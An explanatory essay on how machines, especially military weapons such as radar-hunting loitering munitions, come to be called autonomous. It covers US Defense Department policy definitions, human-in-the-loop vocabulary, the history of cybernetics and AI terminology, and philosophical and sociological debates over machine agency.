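# How Autonomy Is Attributed to Machines, and How People and Machines Share Work in Military Systems

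## What does "autonomous" mean when it is said of a machine?

Machine autonomy is the claimed capacity of a machine to carry out a task without further human input. Engineers use "autonomous" in this sense to describe cars, aircraft and warehouse robots, and armed forces use it to describe weapons. Greek writers applied the word to cities, philosophers later applied it to persons, and it keeps some of that older meaning when people apply it to a device. Scholars disagree about whether machine autonomy is a capacity of the machine alone or something that people ascribe to it, and this disagreement recurs in the debates over drones, air defence and software that proposes targets.

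Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on which definition is used. One example is the loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies to an area, circles there until it finds a target, and destroys itself in the attack. The kind considered here attacks radars, and Israel's Harpy is the best-known example. Before launch, people set its search area and give it a library of radar signals, but they don't choose the particular radar it will hit. In flight, it compares the signals it receives with the library, and when it finds a match it dives on the source.

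### Self-government and unattended work

"Autonomous" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and a Greek city was autonomous when it lived under laws it had made itself. Immanuel Kant applied the idea to persons in the eighteenth century. In his sense, a person has moral autonomy when she binds herself by a law that her own reason recognises, rather than merely following orders or inclinations. Personal autonomy, a looser and more modern notion, means governing one's life by one's own values and plans. A doctor respects it when she accepts a patient's refusal of treatment. The radar-hunting munition has neither kind of autonomy, because it did not adopt the aim of destroying radars, cannot weigh that aim against another, and has no life to govern.

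Roman Wagner and Bert Heinrichs distinguish four notions of autonomy in an article in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a special journal issue (Thimm, Gramelsberger and colleagues, 2024), and warn in their subtitle of the "pitfalls of conceptual pluralism". One such pitfall matters a good deal for weapons. Moral autonomy is usually part of what makes a person answerable for her actions. If an argument shifts from the engineering sense of "autonomous" to the moral one, a device that merely works unattended starts to look like something that could be held responsible.

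Engineers use a less demanding sense of autonomy than Kant's. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double elevation*, quotes the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who says that people in his field often measure a robot's degree of autonomy by relating how much its environment can vary to the mean time between its failures. A welding arm that works only inside its cage scores low on this measure, however long it runs without a fault, while a vehicle that drives for months through rain, traffic and roadworks without failing scores high. The score does not depend on whether the robot chooses anything. The munition is hard to rate this way because it responds to radio signals and little else. It may do well over empty country and badly where the enemy has set up decoy transmitters, so its autonomy in Thrun's sense depends partly on what the enemy does.

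Writers on weapons often try to distinguish "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous", though usage is uneven. An automatic device gives a fixed response to a trigger, as a landmine does when someone steps on it. An automated device follows a longer set of rules, like a programmable thermostat. People tend to reserve "autonomous" for machines that select a course of action in surroundings their makers did not fully foresee. These categories have no sharp boundaries, and the munition seems to fit all three. Its dive is a fixed response to a matching signal, its search pattern is a program, and its crew cannot tell in advance which radar it will strike or when. An engineer who knows the matching rule might well call the weapon automated, while people who watch it disappear over a ridge might call it autonomous, and neither need be mistaken about the facts.

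Automatic systems do not always require human control. A landmine is highly automatic, and it requires none once someone has laid it. Official documents have nevertheless sometimes presented autonomous systems as an advance on automatic ones because they need no human control. *Human–machine autonomies* (Suchman and Weber, 2016) opens with a passage from a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems, according to which research is advancing from automatic systems that require human control towards autonomous systems that make decisions and react without human interaction.

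Automation means having a machine perform a function that a person performed or could perform. An aircrew can listen for a radar, identify it and fire at it, and the munition automates those functions. Agency is the capacity to act or to make a difference, but accounts differ on what it requires. Both the munition and the landmine have agency if making a difference is enough, but it is doubtful that either does if an agent must have intentions and reasons.

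In a 2016 chapter on the autonomy of technological systems and the responsibilities for their use, Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini addressed this confusion by dividing autonomy into three dimensions: independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture. Independence is how much a system does without outside help. Cognitive skills include taking in information, classifying it and planning. Cognitive architecture is the system's internal organisation, above all whether it pursues goals and adapts its behaviour. The division is useful because a machine can rank high on one dimension and low on the others. Once launched, the munition is highly independent, but its skills are narrow, since it can only recognise certain signals and steer towards them. It ranks even lower on architecture if, as in the example, it neither learns in flight nor revises its aim. A program that recognises thousands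 of kinds of object in photographs, but only when an analyst presses a key, has broader skills and much less independence.

A machine's independence can mean what it could do unaided or what its users leave it to do. If users add a data link to a munition that can attack unaided, along with a standing order that an officer must confirm every dive, its technical capacities stay the same, but it now waits for a person's confirmation. Anyone classifying the weapon must decide whether "autonomous" describes the device alone or the device together with the order.

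### The definition in US policy

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Writers most often start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a policy of November 2012. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, quote its glossary, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated", "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This definition is functional, based on what the weapon does after activation and not on intelligence, learning or understanding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

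The classification then depends almost entirely on who selects the target. Suppose that reconnaissance has found one radar battery, and the crew send the munition there with a search area so small that nothing else inside it could match. A person has selected the target, so this use of the weapon is semi-autonomous. Now suppose the crew know only that the enemy keeps mobile radars of a certain type somewhere along a valley. The munition selects which of them to hit, so the use is autonomous, although the hardware and software are identical. A lawyer could argue, however, that "radars of this type in this valley" is itself a specific group of targets, which a person selected. The definition gives no measure of how small a group must be for that argument to work.

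The ambiguity matters somewhat less for the Pentagon's own procedures. An autonomous weapon needs the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second round of approval before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A munition that can search the valley therefore needs the review, even if most crews will only send it to a known battery. Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment) to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. It does not cover this munition because, although a radar is materiel, hunting the enemy's radars is not local defence.

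Once laid, a mine needs no further intervention from an operator, so it might meet the functional definition read literally. Yet the directive excludes mines by name, while it covers guided munitions capable of automated target selection. Bareis and Bächle note a similar unevenness in public debate, where people demand explicit human oversight less strongly for landmines than for weapons they regard as new. Habit and separate legal histories probably do more to explain why people treat mines differently than any difference in how much the weapons do without an operator.

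The directive also assumes that people make many of the decisions about a weapon it calls autonomous. Systems must complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break it off or obtain further input. Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to the defense secretary, lists geographic limits and the possibility of termination among the things the policy secures. For the munition, a commander approves the area and the crew choose the launch time. Analysts and engineers fix the type of target when they compile the signal library, perhaps months earlier and far away. The enemy also plays a part by switching on a radar. The machine settles only which emitter to strike and when. People have already decided much more than that, but the machine's choice may still determine who dies, for instance if a radar of the listed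 type stands beside a hospital.

Other definitions set different thresholds. Suchman and Weber call a weapon autonomous when it automates the identification of targets and the initiation of fire in ways that preclude deliberative human intervention. Without a data link, the munition clearly qualifies. If a link gives an operator three seconds to call off the dive, the directive would still class the munition as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but whether it meets Suchman and Weber's definition depends on whether anyone can deliberate in three seconds. Bareis and Bächle describe a stricter standard, "fully autonomous" weapons entirely beyond human control, which they consider largely a conceptual possibility. The munition does not meet that standard because people set limits on its flight beforehand.

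Loose usage adds to the difficulty. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems. "Unmanned" also causes confusion, because it means only that nobody is on board. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous systems. Yet Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a planned headquarters for the US military's scattered drone efforts whose stated mission is leadership in "autonomous warfare" through "unmanned capabilities", which would presumably include drones that a pilot steers from the ground.

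The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update of the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell in early September. News coverage up to early December 2026 has not reported a new text, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the Pentagon does not announce every revision of its doctrine. Some of the pressure for change concerns what the definition should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials should treat a software kill chain, the linked steps that lead from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If a program at headquarters picks the radar and sends the munition to it, inspecting the munition will not reveal that the program made the selection.

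### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes the person's position. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody approves or supervises the engagement. The munition can operate in all three ways: it may wait for an officer's confirmation, dive unless an operator aborts, or fly with no link at all. The directive's statement of policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and uses none of the three loop phrases. Its standard is more elastic than those phrases, and differs from the "meaningful human control" that many critics of such weapons demand.

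The loop terms don't specify which loop is meant. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had revised in April without public disclosure. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A crew that launches the unlinked munition is in the loop by that definition, because a person initiated the action, but out of it by the usual definition, because no person approved the dive. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Whether that assurance covers the munition depends on whether the critical decision is the launch or the choice of radar.

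### Why scholars study the word

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. Its researchers, many of them sociologists, anthropologists and historians, observe laboratories, workplaces and control rooms, and read policy papers as evidence of how institutions think. Words like "autonomous" interest them because people use such words to classify things. Under the directive, whether a weapon is classified as autonomous determines whether three senior officials review it, and that classification depends on choices about where a task begins and what counts as selecting. Bareis and Bächle conclude that the meanings of "autonomous" and "meaningful human control" are constructed and constructive "rather than descriptive".

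That claim is too strong if it implies that there is nothing to describe. Whether the munition needs a second command before it dives does not depend on what we call it. But this fact alone does not determine whether to call the munition autonomous, as the examples of the valley and the known battery show. Suchman and Weber propose widening the unit of analysis to include the people involved as well as the machine. They say they want to strengthen the case against automating weapons, so they are not neutral, but their proposal can be judged separately from that aim. The munition viewed alone is a machine that finds a radar and attacks it, but if we also consider the commander, the analysts and the launch crew, we see an organisation attacking radars with a device that determines the last details.

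## How did machines come to be called autonomous, and what does the label do?

Histories of machine autonomy often start with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The essay describes "purposeful" machines, with a target-seeking torpedo as its example, but does not use the word "autonomous". Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Their essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

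### Purpose as feedback

The idea came out of gunnery. An anti-aircraft shell may need many seconds to reach a bomber's height, by which time the bomber has moved. Wiener and Bigelow spent part of the war trying to build a predictor, a device that, as Andrew Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, used tracking data to extrapolate where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. If an aircraft flies straight at 100 metres a second and the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, the gun must aim two kilometres ahead of it. The flight time depends on where the gun aims, so the device has to find both together. But a pilot under fire does not fly straight, and Wiener became interested in how people steer.

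Following a moving target also takes correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "feedback" in a narrow sense, to mean that the error between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. Suppose a searchlight beam points 100 metres to the left of an aircraft, and at each step its motor corrects half of the remaining gap. The gap shrinks to 50 metres, then to 25. A motor that corrects a fraction *k* of a gap *e* leaves a gap of (1 − *k*)*e*. If the motor overreacts and *k* is 2.5, the beam goes from 100 metres on one side to 150 on the other, then to 225 on the first side, and the swings keep growing. The essay describes a similar machine, which chases a light and overshoots. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same trouble in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely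 as the glass nears the mouth.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used feedback to defend the word "purpose". Scientists distrusted the word because it seemed to require a later event, the goal, to cause an earlier one. In a feedback device, the present error causes the present correction, so the goal does not have to act backwards in time. They called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they did not think that every machine was. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final state, and a gun can serve a purpose without having one, since someone can just as well fire it at random.

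Yet "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that this was vague. It attributed the purpose both to the torpedo and to whoever interpreted its behaviour. Feedback makes the first attribution more precise, but I doubt it can rule out the second. Suppose a torpedo steers towards propeller noise and hits a noisy decoy. It has failed if its goal was a ship and succeeded if its goal was the loudest noise, and nothing in the steering mechanism settles which description to use.

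"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a stimulus, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The scale covers both animals and machines because it is based only on inputs and outputs. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out a great deal, and lists many structural differences between organisms and machines.

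In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. People might still criticise what the machine had done, but the criticism could come long after it was of any use. An operator with three seconds to call off a munition's dive is in roughly this position. Wiener still saw the purpose as coming from people, however fast the machine acted, and he argued that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

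### Wishful names

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, later said he chose it partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought the field's focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The journalist John Markoff reproduces the remark in *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*. The name therefore set one group of researchers apart from another, as well as describing what they hoped to build.

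Early AI researchers often named parts of their programs after mental abilities. McDermott (1976) criticized the habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He worked in the field himself, and although he thought it close to crackpottery, he was proud of its willingness to explore weird ideas. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code does, and it becomes wishful when it describes what they hope the code will do. A researcher who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, especially himself. McDermott suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether it was still as easy to argue that the program understood anything.

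The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied this complaint to weapons. Sharkey and Suchman (2013), in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, examined the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had argued, in research for the US Army, that robots could be more humane in battle than people. Arkin proposed to give a robot a guilt function. It represents guilt as a single number, V<sub>guilt</sub>, which rises each time the system registers an ethical violation, and the system relies on people to tell it about violations. Once the number passes a fixed threshold, the robot stops firing:

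IF V<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub> THEN P<sub>l-ethical</sub> = 0

Setting the last term to zero withholds lethal force. Sharkey and Suchman compare this to a thermostat that turns off the heat at a certain temperature, and point out that "weapons disabler" would name the function without the connotations of "guilt".

A robot that stops firing after enough reported violations may well be safer than one that carries on, and Arkin is right that robots do not act out of fear. Renaming the variable changes neither point, but it removes a reason to believe that the machine weighs what it has done. That could matter in a parliament, where members might relax a rule if they were told that a robot had a conscience but keep it if they were told that the robot had an automatic cut-out.

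The same exercise works on "autonomous". If we call the radar-hunting munition's property G0034 instead, we can still describe everything the munition does between launch and impact, and we lose only the suggestion that it governs itself.

But new vocabulary sometimes accompanies a real technical advance. Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of how his field talks, observed that people who pair a new technical method with a new way of talking have trouble applying it to real cases. They also need other methods, and the existing ones may pull the new one back towards the old mechanisms and the old talk. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes him as saying that genuine innovation is hard to recognise because some useful methods look like nothing new, while some methods that do very little come with a good story.

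### Cockroaches and learning machines

In the 1980s, roboticists usually programmed robots from the top down, with explicit rules for solving problems. Rodney Brooks at MIT thought the human brain was a poor model for robots. As *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* (2024) recounts, he watched cockroaches, which find their way over complex and unfamiliar ground, and came to stress interaction, situation and embodiment. He built his robots in layers. A low layer might connect a touch sensor directly to the wheels, so the robot backs away from whatever it hits, and a higher layer might make it wander when nothing is in the way. No layer needs a complete map of the room. Brooks wrote in 1991 that he wanted to build completely autonomous mobile agents that people would see as intelligent beings in their own right.

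According to *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007), the word "autonomous" acquired its engineering sense within robotics. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that grew out of Brooks's research, is autonomous in that sense. It cleans a room unattended, but its owner decides that the floor should be clean, picks up the cables beforehand and empties the bin afterwards.

With machine learning, designers specify a machine's behaviour less directly. To train a program to tell a tank from a lorry, engineers choose examples, a measure of error and a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers until errors become rare. They don't write the rule the program ends up using, and they may be unable to say what it is. Training is a form of error correction, as in 1943, but error correction now changes the machine's internal settings as well as its path.

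When a machine does something unexpected, people readily assume it is directing itself. *Crossing the line*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, reports a 2014 talk at a Tel Aviv trade fair in which Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries described a loitering munition as a drone that "thinks and decides for itself". He added that it could even surprise an operator who was not totally clear on its logic. By his account, the surprise comes from what the operator does not know, which is weak evidence that the drone thinks.

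In a summary that Geographical Imaginations reproduces, Suchman and Jutta Weber, a scholar in science and technology studies, argue that cybernetics and behaviour-based robotics challenged the Enlightenment picture of individual agency and thought, but repeated parts of it when designers set out to build intelligent, autonomous machines. The early texts largely support this. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early summary of cybernetics, describes both organisms and machines in terms of signals that travel in closed paths. But Rosenblueth and colleagues began with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" and placed the purpose in the torpedo, rather than in the whole circuit that runs out to the ship and back.

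One could object that every science isolates things in order to study them. An astronomer can calculate the orbit of one planet while still knowing about the others. Isolating the machine does harm only if people later mistake the result for a complete account. Whether they do depends on how they use the label, which is easier to see in official documents than in theory.

### A story of progress

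The Pentagon's 2011–2036 roadmap for unmanned systems, which Sharkey and Suchman quote, contrasts automatic systems, which are fully preprogrammed, with autonomous systems, which are "self-directed toward a goal" and "governed by laws and strategies". On this account, autonomous systems are special because they can pursue a goal in unpredictable situations. The torpedo of 1943 already steered itself to a goal without outside control, so the claim that autonomous systems are new depends almost entirely on their ability to handle unpredictable situations.

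Suchman (2016) disputes that claim in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for UN talks on autonomous weapons. She argues that military rules are vague because commanders count on people to interpret them on the spot, whereas designers must specify the exact conditions under which a machine acts. The laws of war essentially define a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and she sees no way to turn that definition into a recognition algorithm.

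Her argument is strongest against systems that follow handwritten rules. She adds in a note that learning systems still depend on specified data formats. That is true, but those formats include video and ordinary language, and programs trained on them can respond sensibly to scenes that no designer described. That does not mean they can tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one. She puts the burden of proof on those who claim that machines can make such distinctions, which seems right for a weapon.

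*Human–machine autonomies* opens with a sentence from a roadmap that describes research as "advancing" from automatic systems to autonomous ones, as though nobody in particular were driving it. But Gonsalves, speaking about the US Army's roadmap to 2035, warned that without investment now, "you'll never reach the end of the road map" (Shephard Media, *US seeing implications of UAS roadmap*). Such a forecast is also a request for money, and if the money comes, the forecast becomes more likely to come true and harder to reverse. Suchman, in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, uses the term "irreversibility" for how investment and infrastructure make a project steadily harder to undo.

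The 2011 edition also assured readers that people would keep control over the use of force for the foreseeable future. The Pentagon could therefore use the same document to reassure people who fear the research while still promising progress to its funders.

The US Department of Defense conceded in its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* that the armed forces had bought their unmanned fleet in a hurry and that its parts generally could not exchange information with each other or with other systems. A working group had counted 29 gaps. Bomb-disposal robots were modified commercial products with different control units, proprietary software and limited autonomy. The remedies were committees, common standards, certification and software to translate between data formats, all of which take a lot of human work. Interoperability was still a main theme of the next edition five years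 later, alongside autonomy, according to Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018). The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons*, by contrast, pictures tasks and awareness flowing "smoothly, simply, and seamlessly" between airmen and machines.

### Imaginaries

In science and technology studies, an imaginary is a shared, institutionally supported picture of a technological future that guides decisions in the present. An imaginary need not be false. Bareis and Bächle argue that the term "autonomous weapon" is so vague that people fill in its meaning with geopolitical scenarios, ethical questions, national policies and science fiction. The adjective on its own makes weapons appear to act independently and without any human supervision, according to HIIG's *autonomous weapon systems*, a page from the Berlin internet research institute where Bächle works. Planners also use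 invented futures deliberately when they commission fiction to inform decisions and run war games, some of them now with language models.

In a 2022 article comparing Chinese and US military policy, Bächle and Bareis called "autonomous weapons" a geopolitical signifier. Roughly, this means that governments use the phrase to say something about national power, which they can do before they have a working weapon.

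The 2025 volume that Bareis and Bächle edited covers such pictures in several countries. Jennifer Rooke traces American hopes for a disruptive air weapon back to the early twentieth century, and Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan use a survey to study stories about weaponised AI in India. Christoph Ernst compares the military network imaginaries of 2000 and 2020, tracing a shift from network-centric warfare, the doctrine of linking sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data, to the newer idea of autonomous warfighting networks. That shift complicates the label, because if a network finds the target and assigns a weapon to it, there may be no single drone to call autonomous.

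Jens Hälterlein's chapter is about how participants in the Future Combat Air System, a Franco-German-Spanish project for a crewed fighter accompanied by drones, imagine responsible AI. One illustration shows the interface of the E-AID, an "ethical AI demonstrator" made for the project. Such an interface can show a pilot what the software recommends and offer a choice, but that doesn't establish whether a pilot in combat would have the time or information to choose well.

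Bareis and Bächle also hold that ethical debate helps make its subject real. They have a point, since a panel on whether robots may choose whom to kill takes such robots for granted, and its audience may leave thinking them closer than they are. But the same debate can push officials to state what a weapon actually does, so it could either strengthen or weaken that impression.

### What a demonstration leaves out of view

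In the autumn of 2013, a B-1 bomber launched an experimental anti-ship missile off southern California. According to a *New York Times* report that Geographical Imaginations quotes, pilots directed the missile at first. Halfway to its destination, it "severed communication with its operators", then "decided" which of three ships to attack and struck an unmanned freighter.

This account of the flight may be accurate, but it leaves out most of the people involved. Somebody presumably planned when the link would go dead. Others had to position the ships, keep other traffic away, load whatever data the missile used to tell one ship from another, and measure the result. Any test needs such work, but it happens earlier or elsewhere, so a spectator sees only a missile and a ship.

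The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous, but officials and the manufacturer declined to explain how it selects targets because the information was classified. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had searched freely among the ships or had matched one of them to a profile that people had given it.

Organisers can hide labour without meaning to. At the finals of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency ran, humanoid robots turned valves, climbed stairs and fell over in front of a crowd while their operators sat at computers out of sight of the course. The agency was open about the operators, and it had degraded the communication links so that the robots would have to do more by themselves. But people who have seen only the video clips have not seen the operators.

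A successful demonstration also doesn't show that a machine will work reliably in use. In the 1980s, when the United States was planning a computerised defence against nuclear missiles, the computer scientist David Parnas pointed out that software can do exactly what its specification requires and still fail when real conditions differ from those the specification assumed. Suchman concludes that simulated tests can check whether software meets its specification but can never guarantee reliable performance in use. Developers would need repeated trials in realistic conditions, which she considers impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. Her claim holds for a defence against nuclear attack, which nobody can test in realistic conditions, but it looks too strong for small drones, which both sides in Ukraine have used in huge numbers and which their makers can revise after each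 failure.

### The case for the label

Many engineers would say they call machines autonomous because those machines do unaided what earlier ones could not, and they are often right. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has tables of weapons "with autonomous engagement", including air defences, robotic sentries, loitering weapons and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles approaching a vehicle. Since a peace institute can list these weapons, the class is more than a marketing invention.

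More recent machines strengthen the case. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers through several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. In Ukraine, some attack drones keep steering towards a target after jamming cuts their radio link. The Pentagon's directive would probably class these drones as semi-autonomous, because an operator has usually picked the target. Even so, they complete attacks that would have failed with older drones.

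People still support such machines. Waymo employs remote staff who advise a car when its software cannot interpret a situation, and other workers charge and clean it. But this work, though hidden, can still be less than the work it replaces. If each car needed a remote worker's attention for three minutes an hour, one worker could do the job of up to twenty drivers, or somewhat fewer because some calls would coincide. "Autonomous" describes that change reasonably well as long as people go on to ask how much help the car needs and from whom, rather than assuming it needs none. Counting interventions during a loitering munition's flight would give zero and leave out the people who had set the limits of that flight beforehand.

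## Is autonomy a property of the machine or something people ascribe to it?

Researchers can count how often people step in with a taxi or a munition, but philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether that count measures a capacity of the machine or describes a whole arrangement of people and equipment. Some sociologists instead ask how people come to treat a machine as an agent. Most of these writers base their conclusions about autonomy on discussions of agency, although a device such as a landmine can work unattended without clearly being an agent.

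### Minds and levels of abstraction

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) gives a standard philosophical definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980) is the best-known argument that running a program is not enough to give a computer this capacity. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of English instructions. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and copies out the reply that the book prescribes. His replies could pass for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them.

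Searle argued that an agent must have mental states that are about things, as a wish for coffee is about coffee. Philosophers call this property intentionality. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form, and the man in the room does that perfectly without the symbols meaning anything to him. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough to make something an agent. He did not rule out thinking machines, but said they would need "the same causal powers as brains" (quoted in Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle, *Agents without Agency*, 2025).

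Critics answered that the understanding might belong to the room as a whole rather than to the man. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book, leave the room and still understand nothing, though a critic can say that the memorised system understands even if the man does not. The dispute matters little for the radar-hunting munition, because an engineer who calls it autonomous claims only that it can fly for hours without a person's help. It can do that even if Searle is right and it does not mean to attack anything.

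*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes a related case against machine agency, arguing that AI systems get their aims from outside and behave deterministically except where developers have deliberately added randomness. These points would also count against human agency, since human brains may be deterministic too and soldiers also get their orders from outside. The paper's practical argument is stronger. Anyone who traces a system's behaviour back to design decisions arrives at the organisations that built or bought it.

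In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed defining agents without mentioning minds. They start from a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer takes into account. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if experience can change the rules it follows in changing state.

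A noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s shows why the level matters. Each box stood for a board position and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. An operator shook the right box, drew a bead and played that move, then added beads after a win and removed them after a loss. An opponent who sees only the games, and not the operator, sees a player that improves with experience. Someone who can also see the boxes sees that the operator adds and removes beads by a fixed rule.

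Agency in this sense is relative to a level, but once observers agree on the level, they can check whether the machine meets the conditions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to accounts that infer agency from outward behaviour, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Floridi and Sanders could answer this objection by choosing a level that includes the mechanism. They have more difficulty saying who should choose the level. They would base the choice on the purpose of the inquiry, but a manufacturer writing a brochure and an investigator writing an accident report have different purposes, and each can pick a level that suits their own.

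### Predicting a machine by its purposes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's position falls between property and ascription. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it with his example of a chess program. An opponent can best predict the program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop threatens the queen, then working out what a player with that want and belief would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with predicting a thing's behavior from its design or its physics. In his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

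People adopt the stance, but whether it is useful depends on the machine's behaviour. It is hardly useful for a thermostat, since anything people can predict from "it wants the room at 20 degrees" they can also predict from "the switch closes below 20 degrees". The munition is nearly as simple, and anyone who knows its library of radar signals can predict its dives without assuming that it wants to destroy radars. Nobody can follow the millions of positions that a chess program examines, so talking about its wants and beliefs helps people predict its moves.

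One difficulty is that the intentional stance is more useful to people who know less about the machine. A chess program's opponent needs it more than a programmer who can pause the machine and inspect its calculations. Dennett would answer that the pattern in the program's play exists whether or not either of them uses it. That seems right, but a useful pattern does not prove there is a mind behind it, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that claims about artificial intentionality need more support than the use of intentional vocabulary.

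People can also switch between stances without confusion. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an interview study of people who set up their own AI companions, one woman had scheduled her companion to wake at certain times, and it then searched a school's website. She attributed the waking to her own settings and the choice of activity to the companion. In *Dancing around 'autonomy' in AI/human encounters*, Emma Dahlin similarly found in her fieldwork that people ascribed autonomous features to an AI system in some situations and denied them in others.

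### Anything that makes a difference

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, thought that definitions like Searle's had made sociologists overlook most of what holds social life together. If only intentional humans act, he wrote in 2005, "it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket, a door closer" or a list could act. He and others developed actor-network theory, in which an actor is anything whose removal would change what happens. A speed bump counts as an actor because drivers speed up if a council removes it, and the council may then have to send a police officer to slow them down. Susanne Krasmann applies a similar definition to algorithms and says that making a difference requires no consciousness, motives or intention.

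Actor-network theory readily grants machines agency but makes it harder to call them autonomous. Its proponents treat agency as an effect of a network, so neither a driver nor the speed bump that slows the car acts alone. Likewise, a munition makes a difference only together with its launcher, its signal library and an enemy who switches on a radar.

In *Agency*, the political theorist Sharon Krause points out that the concept of agency helps to describe where events come from and also picks out the sources that people can properly hold to account. She mentions Hurricane Katrina, which caused great misery in New Orleans. The hurricane was an actor by Latour's test, but nobody can demand an explanation from it, as they can from the officials responsible for the levees. Latour could reply that he was describing how events come about, not assigning blame, but then anyone who wants to assign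 blame needs another concept.

Monica Casper, a feminist sociologist, raised a more political objection in *Reframing and grounding nonhuman agency* (1994), using the fetus as her example. When surgeons speak of a fetus as a patient that acts and has its own interests, the discussion can leave out the pregnant woman on the operating table. As Timaite and Castelle summarise her argument, granting agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from human power and from the people who should answer for it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* makes the same argument about AI, saying that calling a system an independent agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that use it for their own ends.

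Attributing agency to a thing can hide the people responsible, but it doesn't have to. When investigators name a faulty brake as the cause of a crash, they can trace the fault to the manufacturer, as long as they don't stop at the brake. Latour's method requires them to keep going, but it doesn't establish which of the many actors they find should be held responsible.

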